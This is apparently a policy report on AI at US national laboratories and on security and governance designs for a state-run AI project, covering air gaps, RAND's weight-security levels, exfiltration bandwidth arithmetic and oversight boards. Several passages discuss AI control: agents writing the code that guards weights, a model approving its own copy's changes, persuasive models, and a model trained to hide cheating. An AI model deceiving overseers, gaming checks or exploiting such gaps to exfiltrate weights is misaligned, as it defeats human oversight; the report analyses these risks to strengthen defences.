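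Another challenge would use AI in safety planning at hazardous plants, partly to remove "red tape". AI might have caught the wheat-based cat litter that burst the drum at WIPP by comparing the ingredients in the waste-packing procedure. But such mistakes would become more likely if AI helped managers justify dropping checks, and DOE is already rewriting its safety rules without showing which ones it can safely drop.

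### Testing models for dangerous knowledge

The laboratories also help companies test whether their models could help someone build a weapon. Few people outside the weapons complex can judge whether an answer about bomb design is dangerously accurate, and those who can are not free to tell the company why.

NNSA began testing Claude for nuclear knowledge in a top-secret computing environment in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Because NNSA could not share weapon secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, NNSA's experts supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to write artificial conversations for testing. In testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying conversations and flagged none of the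 harmless ones.

That is a good result, but a small test cannot show that false alarms are rare enough. If the test had included 100 harmless conversations, for example, a perfect score would still be consistent with a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent. That rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Polygraph screening has the same weakness, but Anthropic can easily review a flagged conversation, and a false alarm need not ruin anyone's career.

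OpenAI's work with Los Alamos has concentrated on biology. Before the Venado agreement, the company worked with the laboratory's biologists to assess whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes tests the two developed for models that handle images as well as text, in conditions closer to those of a real laboratory, but gives no results. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories also spent a day trying AI models on problems from their own fields and giving the developers feedback.

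Very little of this is alignment research. Testing whether a model can explain how to enrich uranium is useful, but it does not show whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The classifier guards against malicious users but would not stop a model from deceiving an honest user. Los Alamos scientists have come closer with a method for detecting inputs that an attacker has altered to fool an AI system, a reliability problem that overlaps with alignment.

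Staff at Los Alamos also seem to give little thought to alignment. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's AI office, told Vox that he and his colleagues did not discuss the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe: "I don't think I've ever had that conversation." This evidence comes from a single visit by one journalist. The laboratory has many people who know how to look for rare failures in dangerous machines, but it has not publicly assigned them to look for such failures in o3.

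### What the air gap protects

An air gap removes the easiest ways to steal weights. A hacker abroad cannot reach Venado directly, so a thief would need someone inside. The people inside have clearances, and most of them see only the model's answers, not its weights. The government would probably respond more forcefully to an attack on a nuclear laboratory than to one on a software company. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this could deter some attackers.

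These protections did much less for o3 than they might seem to, because OpenAI was also selling the public access to the model and so kept other copies of the weights in commercial data centres. A foreign intelligence service that wanted o3 would have had no reason to start with the copy at Los Alamos. The air gap mainly protects what the scientists type into the model, which is worth protecting for its own sake. It would protect the weights only if the other copies were equally secure, or if the laboratory had a model that nobody else possessed.

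An air gap also does little to stop insiders. The Los Alamos archivist took classified files home from a vault in 2006, and Lee moved his files off the secure network himself. In 2023, DOE could not say how many stand-alone classified networks it had, let alone monitor them all. If someone had tampered with a model during training, the fault would already have been in the weights when the guards carried them in.

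CSIS was more worried about the systems around the classified ones. Companies and laboratories prepare data, test software and exchange files on unclassified networks. The administration has also proposed an American Science Cloud that would make the laboratories' scientific data available to government, industry and universities. An attacker could target whichever partner had the weakest security. CSIS cited Silk Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has used stolen passwords for software services to reach its victims' cloud data.

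CSIS recommended strict identity checks for the cloud's users and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. That would protect the secrets, but the "single integrated system" would be only partly integrated. The Genesis Mission's planners expect discoveries to come from combining data that DOE has kept separate, but combining data in the weapons archive would conflict with the need-to-know rule.

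### The SharePoint intrusion

Attackers broke into NNSA in July 2025, between the arrival of o3's weights and the public announcement. They exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, before Microsoft had fully repaired it. The flaw was in the version that organisations run on their own servers. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for much of the wider campaign, which affected organisations around the world.

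DOE said that the attacks began to affect it on 18 July and reached "a very small number of systems". It attributed the limited impact to its widespread use of Microsoft's cloud, which did not have the flaw. A source told Bloomberg News that they knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. In October, the trade publication CSO reported that foreign hackers had used SharePoint to get into the Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons, but it did not establish that they had reached classified networks or production equipment. Nothing public suggests that anyone reached Venado.

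The intrusion therefore supports both sides of the argument. The separation between classified and unclassified systems seems to have held, but a weapons agency with a large security budget was running vulnerable software on its ordinary office network. Such a network can contain staff lists, building plans and delivery schedules, which would help someone bribe an administrator or intercept a briefcase.

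CSIS had also feared that a government might mistake commercial spying near nuclear systems for preparation for an attack, and retaliate too strongly. The SharePoint case is mildly reassuring, because hackers got into the nuclear weapons agency itself and the United States did not publicly treat the breach as anything more than espionage.

### Running a model and training one

OpenAI brought a finished model to Los Alamos. Technicians load the weights onto Venado's chips, users send in text, and the chips calculate a reply. The weights do not change, and few people need to handle them. OpenAI could also keep its algorithmic secrets to itself, since a laboratory can run a model without knowing how the company trained it.

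Training would be much harder to isolate. Researchers change the code every day, bring in new data and outside software, and save many unfinished copies of the weights. They need to inspect the model when something goes wrong, and they know the methods a rival would most want. Venado's smooth start is weak evidence that a laboratory could train a model behind an air gap.

Venado would also be too small to train a frontier model. Vox put its speed at about 10 quintillion (10¹⁹) calculations a second. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Venado would need about 19 months to do that many at the speed Vox gave, and longer in practice, because real training runs never reach a computer's advertised speed.

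Los Alamos National Laboratory trains its own models, including one that predicts how materials crack, and hopes to extend that model to other kinds of science. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a leaflet from the laboratory's government affairs office, proposes using weapons test data to build "frontier-class AI models". The leaflet is a request for money, and the laboratory has not announced that it has trained such a model.

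A middle course is to train a company's finished model further on secret data. Vox wrote that old test results were "now training data" for AI, but did not make clear whether this meant o3 or the laboratory's specialised models. The distinction has legal consequences because training changes a model's weights, while pasting a secret document into a question does not. If the laboratory trained o3 on warhead designs, the new weights might themselves contain Restricted Data, and OpenAI could no longer take them back or let its uncleared alignment researchers examine them. A state-run effort would face this problem with every model it trained on secrets, so before training starts it should decide which outside researchers need access.

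## Designs for a state-run AI effort, tested against the record

OpenAI kept its own copies of o3 when it delivered the model to Los Alamos, so nobody had to decide whether the government should own a frontier model or who could order its training to stop. A state-run effort would require both decisions. Several authors have suggested how to make them, and many of their ideas come from the nuclear weapons programme.

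### The main proposals

RAND's SL5 standard sets out how to protect weights, whoever owns them. Except for copies that serve customers, the weights would stay on a network with no outside connection, and nobody could go near the machines unsupervised. Several people would have to approve any data that left, and the total, including data on drives and paper, could not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. The operator would need eight independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the other seven failed. Security would also take priority over keeping the model running, so an engineer could not plug in a laptop to diagnose an urgent fault.

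Nobody could meet this standard in 2024. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the government spend two or three years developing the missing tools, so that they exist before a model has to be protected. The first secure sites would be small and would run models without training them. They could also house a model whose dangers were discovered only after its developer had trained it. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and partnerships with companies would run them, "similar to DOE national laboratories". Every three months, teams from the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break in, sometimes with an employee's login, and the operator would have to fix the weaknesses they found.

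Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, describe a whole national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. The authors, from the company Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists among them, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run such a fast-moving project from day to day. AI companies would therefore do the work under DOE's supervision. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI, while private investors would fund the rest and earn money from any models that were safe to sell. The project would also work with intelligence agencies to disrupt China's AI projects. (The public copy has long deletions, including much of what the finished AI would be for.)

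In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven features to make a government takeover of frontier AI less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should take over. They are channels for warnings and dissent, rules for pausing, a board with binding authority, auditors with a separate team to estimate risk, a division to plan for international crises, a project to develop ways to verify treaties, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research.

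*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) would leave the companies in charge. It examines seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlines three possible ones for AI. In the strictest, a regulator in the Commerce Department would sort developers by the computing power they used in training, and those that used more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to defend their models against foreign states. The second would cover only companies that wanted to sell to federal agencies. In the third, the industry would certify itself.

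| Proposal | Owner | Operator | Guards | Who checks | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL5 | Any | Any | The operator's security team, probably with government help | Outside teams that attack the system | The security team can veto unsafe arrangements |
| Nevo's data centres | Government | Public-private partnership | Defense Department and intelligence agencies | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Not specified |
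| Harris and Harris's project | Public-private partnership under DOE | AI companies | Cleared contractors and intelligence agencies | A government oversight team and an ombudsman for AI control | Leaders who must jointly approve major training runs |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's features | Government | Government staff and contractors | Air-gapped data centres | Auditors, a risk team and the board | Technical staff briefly; the board or the president for longer |
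| Mitch and colleagues' strictest regime | Companies | Companies | Companies | A regulator, helped by government hackers | The regulator |
| Their regime for federal suppliers | Companies | Companies | Companies | Outside assessors | Nobody, but agencies can stop buying |
| Their industry regime | Companies | Companies | Companies | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Nobody, but the committee can withdraw its certificate |

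Apart from the president, only Hastings-Woodhouse's board and the regulator in the strictest company regime could clearly stop training against the managers' wishes. The three AI bills before Congress in December 2026 come closest to that regime, since all of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the regulator's fines at a share of revenue, such as 2 per cent. A company with $50 billion in revenue could then owe up to $1 billion, though the threat of a halt to its training would probably deter it more. Mitch and colleagues also found that existing regulators seldom use their harshest penalties and usually give offenders time to fix the problem.

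Allied governments could share a project, each contributing money, chips or staff. This would widen the pool of researchers, but each country would have to trust the others' vetting, as the United States trusted Britain's when it accepted Fuchs. Harris and Harris would instead share the benefits of the AI with allies and work with the Dutch, Japanese and German governments to protect the supply of chipmaking machines. This would bring some of the advantages of an alliance without giving more people access to the weights.

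### How fast a model can leave

The time it takes to copy a model over a network is the model's size in bits divided by the speed of the link. Two terabytes of weights is 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying them takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes about 185 days.

However, RAND warned that a thief may not need the whole file. A model can still work fairly well if engineers store each weight in four bits. If the original used sixteen bits per weight, the compressed copy would take up 500 gigabytes. The third column below uses SL5's monthly limit, and the last row covers a 20-page description of a training method.

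| What leaves | 1 gigabit a second | 1 megabit a second | 50 gigabytes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights (2 terabytes) | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 40 months |
| Compressed weights (500 gigabytes) | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 10 months |
| Description of a method (60 kilobytes) | Under a thousandth of a second | Half a second | Well within the limit |

To be safe, RAND recommended setting limits as if a model were at most a tenth of its file size. On that assumption, a limit of 50 gigabytes a month would let a two-terabyte model out in four months, so SL5 depends on the people who approve each transfer as well as on the limit. SL5 also includes the lower levels' measures, one of which is a physical limit on permanent connections, such as a slow cable, that a hacker cannot speed up by changing a setting. RAND's example of a physical limit would let out 5 per cent of the weights' size a year,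 or 100 gigabytes for the two-terabyte model.

The specialists RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would hamper legitimate work without stopping anyone. The arithmetic supports the first group as long as the link is the only way out. But in 2006 the Los Alamos archivist took files from a vault on a flash drive, so central storage also needs blocked ports and a ban on personal devices near the machines. RAND recommends both.

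None of this protects a method that someone can memorize. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A spy could pass on such an insight in conversation, without sending an email.

Protecting such secrets requires vetting, counterintelligence and buildings in which outsiders cannot eavesdrop. It also requires deciding which few secrets are worth protecting, because researchers cannot work well if they have to treat every idea as secret. Even some of those few will not last. Harris and Harris credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with three fairly simple techniques that together made training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published them. They take this as evidence of how valuable such ideas are, but it also shows that a rival can find them without spying.

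The two kinds of protection can conflict. A researcher who only needs to send questions to a model and read its answers loses little when output is limited, but limits on conversation could keep that researcher from learning about a training method that explains why the model behaves badly. A project should therefore be much stricter about copying weights than about discussion among its own staff.

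### Signatures, vetting and the security office

At SL3 and above, RAND would let no more than 20 people make full copies of the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy first. At least two people would have to approve any change to the software that guards the weights. From SL4, each change would also have to wait about a day so that others could see it and object. The NSA adopted a similar two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its documents in 2013. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that two authorised people must now sign off on the agency's decisions about sensitive data.

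Two signatures are less useful if the first person can choose the second, because a spy like Greenglass would look for a willing colleague. The software should therefore pick the second approver, preferably from another team. The day's wait also helps, because a spy with an accomplice would still have to worry about everyone else who might look at the change.

Harris and Harris want vetting that is faster and more thorough than the government's usual clearance. They were told that investigators overlook public records, commercial data and even some of the government's own files. More thorough checks might well have exposed Koval, who left his years in the Soviet Union off his application. They would do less against someone with an honest past whom a foreign government later bribes or threatens.

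This is a serious problem in AI because so many researchers have family abroad. A senior researcher at one leading company told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at such companies were born abroad and that many were Chinese citizens. Harris and Harris say Chinese intelligence pressures ethnic Chinese people, including some American citizens, through relatives in China. The two would vet such people closely but also make it easier for foreign researchers to get clearance.

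A project could ask everyone, whatever their ancestry, whether a foreign government could threaten someone they love. It should also promise that people will not automatically lose their jobs for reporting a threat. Otherwise they will have a reason to keep quiet, and the project may repeat the damage that the Lee affair did to recruitment.

RAND's SL4 also calls for a security team of about 100 people with "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises with developers, managers and users. A former OpenAI researcher's account gives this some support. The researcher told Harris and Harris that two flaws together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and that managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. This is only one person's word, but it is easy to believe of a company racing its competitors.

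A powerful security office can still fail if another office thinks it has the same job, as DOE and NNSA found after the 1999 reorganisation. An AI project should have one security office, with the power to order repairs. Someone above it should settle disputes, because the office will probably refuse too much if no one can overrule it.

### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse modelled her board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but would have Congress give it the power to forbid activities. Its members would be civilians with expertise in AI risk. A large majority of them would have to approve the project's work at four kinds of checkpoint: before training a model, between the main training and the later refinements, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team would have to present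 a safety case for going ahead, and the work would stop if it could not.

The nuclear board has lost all but one of its members, and DOE has refused many of its requests and carried on as before. Hastings-Woodhouse's design would remove much of the incentive to weaken a board this way, because the project could not pass a checkpoint without a vote, and empty seats would therefore stop the work. A president who wanted to move faster would have to change the law or appoint friendlier members, and both would be easier to notice than leaving seats vacant.

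Another weakness of the design is that nobody agrees on who is qualified to sit on the board. Nuclear safety engineers have well-established training, but most of the 111 AI experts in a survey Hastings-Woodhouse cites had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would look for members at independent safety organisations and among people who test military technology. Critics could reasonably object that people at safety organisations already believe AI is dangerous. But those people have at least studied the question, and the board would oversee only technical safety, not how to use AI against other countries.

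She also expects the board to refuse fairly often, because a convincing safety case for a very advanced model may be impossible for now. It is unclear whether a board would keep refusing for months while a rival country caught up. Harris and Harris would divide the decision among leaders responsible for strategy, security and control. That might be quicker, but those leaders would all work for the project.

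Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run in an emergency. They would call a designated colleague whose only task is to carry out the request, and who would avoid talking to the model in case it was persuasive. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, and eventually from the board. Toyota similarly lets anyone on the production line stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse her rule, but finding out whether a warning is real is worth an hour's delay.

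### Dissent and the second team

Staff also need a way to object to slower problems. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report a concern from those that have to resolve it. She bases her proposal on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review a technical disagreement. In her version, a representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector could appeal.

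Fowler's 1974 letter about unsafe bombs reached the right general but did not oblige anyone to settle the disagreement. A resolution procedure with a deadline would have forced an answer, although not necessarily the right one.

Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that no one has tested whether the main whistleblower laws protect people who use such channels. Contractors have protection if they report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but a researcher may have good reason to worry about a model without being able to say exactly what it will do. She proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Some weak complaints would qualify, but a panel could dismiss them with fairly little effort.

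Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a second technical team of auditors, who would try to prove the first team wrong by attacking the project's alignment methods as well as its models. The methods need testing because a fix can look successful while hiding a larger fault. For example, developers might train a model not to admit to cheating and conclude that it had stopped cheating. Another team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in the response, so that it would not be tempted to skew its estimates.

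The second team should choose its own methods and have enough computing power to use them. If it borrowed the first team's tests, it could repeat the first team's mistakes, as the nuclear design laboratories did when both relied on two-dimensional simulations. Harris and Harris recommend reserving a substantial share of the project's computing power and staff for control research. They note that OpenAI had promised such a share and that departing staff suggested it had not kept the promise.

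### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Unlike a warhead, which can be stored for decades and still work, a model is useful only if people can query it, and a commercial model may have millions of users. Each answer reveals something about the model. A rival can collect a large number of answers and train a smaller model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Researchers have also recovered parts of one of OpenAI's models just by sending it queries. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights.

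This makes the project that Harris and Harris describe hard to fund. Investors would earn their return from models that the project could sell securely, but the most capable models would be the hardest to sell securely. Harris and Harris doubt that the government would pay for everything itself, because the largest cloud companies alone expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget.

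The wartime government also had little competition for physicists. AI researchers can work for companies that pay extremely well, or go abroad. By one measure cited by AI Frontiers, nearly half of the top researchers come from China. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the publication that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Harris and Harris think many of the best researchers would accept the inconvenience because they see the work as a calling.

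Both could be right about different people. The problem may also be smaller than it sounds. Nevo explained that SL5's strictest rules would affect only the small groups who work directly with the full weights. But if those groups include the people who understand the models best, even a few refusals would hurt the effort.

AI also changes faster than nuclear institutions do. After the Los Alamos waste drum burst, it took nearly five years to replace the contractor that ran the laboratory. OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 to government users about 15 months after it delivered o3 to Los Alamos. A project that needed a year to clear a researcher or approve new software would fall behind. The same pace makes stolen weights lose value quickly, so a thief delayed six months by a slow link may end up with a model that has already been overtaken.

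The last difference has no nuclear counterpart. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, themselves use the systems a project has to protect. As early as February 2025, people at AI companies told Harris and Harris that AI was writing up to half of their company's code. An agent that writes the code that protects the model weights has more opportunity to cause harm than most human employees.

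Agents undermine some of the older safeguards. The government cannot vet an agent through background interviews, as it does with staff, and a fault from training will be in every copy. If one agent writes a change and another copy of the same model approves it, the approval is not an independent check. A person or a differently trained model should give the second approval. A human reviewer must also have time to read the change, which will be harder as agents produce more code than people can check.

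Harris and Harris would stop anyone from using a highly persuasive model alone. Hastings-Woodhouse would treat each new permission for an AI system as a decision for the board. This is sensible for access to the weights or the internet, but the board could not vote on every folder an agent needs to open. Ordinary staff would have to handle routine permissions, with automatic limits on what they could grant.

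### Whether a national project would add to the danger

A state-run project might protect its models better and still make the world more dangerous. Harris and Harris accept that China would notice the project from its electricity use. They expect China to speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American data centres. They also describe an attack costing less than $30,000 that could close a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. After such an attack, the project might have to move its models somewhere less secure, where they would be easier to steal.

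They answer that China has the same reasons to spy on and sabotage private companies. This is partly right, but their project would also disrupt Chinese AI work from the start. A foreign government would probably find that more threatening than a company selling chatbots, and would have trouble telling a defensive project from an attempt at permanent military superiority. Barnett and Scher also judged the risk of war higher under a national project.

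The uncertainty about control makes haste harder to justify. Harris and Harris spoke with 12 current and former researchers at AI companies, whose estimates of the chance of losing control of superintelligence typically ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. These are opinions, and nobody knows how to calculate the true figure. But American reactor designers must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, so a reactor whose own engineers gave it a 10 per cent chance of disaster would not get a licence.

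The best safety argument for a single project is that it could slow down without losing to an American competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could set one threshold for pausing, whereas private developers have an incentive to weaken their rules if a competitor does. A single project would still face competition from China. She therefore wants it to be able to give up the race, and wants a national laboratory such as Sandia to develop ways to check whether other countries are obeying a treaty. This work would need less secrecy than building the models, so foreign scientists could join it.

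Harris and Harris also want the power to halt the effort if security, control or oversight breaks down. They would support research on chips that could help enforce an agreement, but they report that no security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. Without the prospect of an agreement, a halt would let China go ahead, and few leaders would choose that. A government that wants to be able to use its power to pause should therefore fund verification from the start.

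The strictest company regime would be less provocative, because it would protect the weights without announcing a national race. But it would leave several companies competing, and their security would depend on how well the regulator did its job. On present evidence, such a regime seems a better starting point than a single project. Nevo's secure data centres could be useful under either arrangement.

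### Alignment research behind the fence

Some alignment researchers only need to question a model, but those who work on interpretability study its internal calculations to find out why it gives the answers it does. RAND acknowledges that popular interpretability software does not meet even RAND's SL3 rules, because it gives researchers full access to the weights.

RAND suggests two ways around this. In one, researchers send their code to a secure server that holds the weights and receive limited output, perhaps one gigabyte each per month. In the other, up to 50 people work freely with the weights in an isolated room and take nothing out.

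If a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token the model reads, recording those numbers takes two megabytes per token. With one gigabyte, the researcher could take home a record covering 500 tokens, or about 375 words. The analysis would therefore have to happen on the secure server, with only charts and summaries leaving it. This is inconvenient but feasible if the project provides enough computing power there and engineers to adapt the software. Fifty researchers with a gigabyte each would also use up SL5's entire monthly allowance, so managers would have to decide in advance how much of it alignment research gets.

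Critics from outside the project are harder to accommodate, though AI companies already let some in. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR, an independent safety organisation, to evaluate their most advanced models, which makes METR something like an outside auditor.

An evaluator of this kind is most useful if it can see evidence that the developer keeps from the public. It could then say whether that evidence was more worrying than the published account, without revealing the evidence.

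A state-run project could copy this arrangement, but its outsiders would need clearances, and officials could use secrecy to suppress an embarrassing conclusion. One remedy could be modelled on the nuclear laboratory directors' yearly letters, which the energy and defence secretaries must pass on unaltered. Evaluators could write a full classified report for Congress and a short public one. Officials could remove secrets from the public version but not change its verdict. In a related proposal, Harris and Harris would have the project's own overseers talk directly and constantly to technical staff. The two were told that some companies use their policy teams to filter what the government hears.

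Outside evaluators would still need the right to choose what they examined. A developer that commissions an evaluation can decide what to show the evaluators, and a government project that had the same control could stop sharing evidence whenever the findings became awkward. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board the same access to data centres, information and staff that on-site contractors have. The board could extend that access to cleared outside evaluators and refuse to approve the next training run until those evaluators had finished.

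Much alignment research would not need to be secret. A test for deception or a method for examining a model's internal calculations can often be published without the weights it was tried on. Publishing it would help rivals too, but that is mostly an advantage, because an American project would not be safe from a dangerous AI built by another country. Some methods would also make models more capable or reveal how the project trains them, and those would need review before publication. The reviewers should include alignment researchers, since security officers are more likely to be blamed for a leak than for withholding a useful paper.
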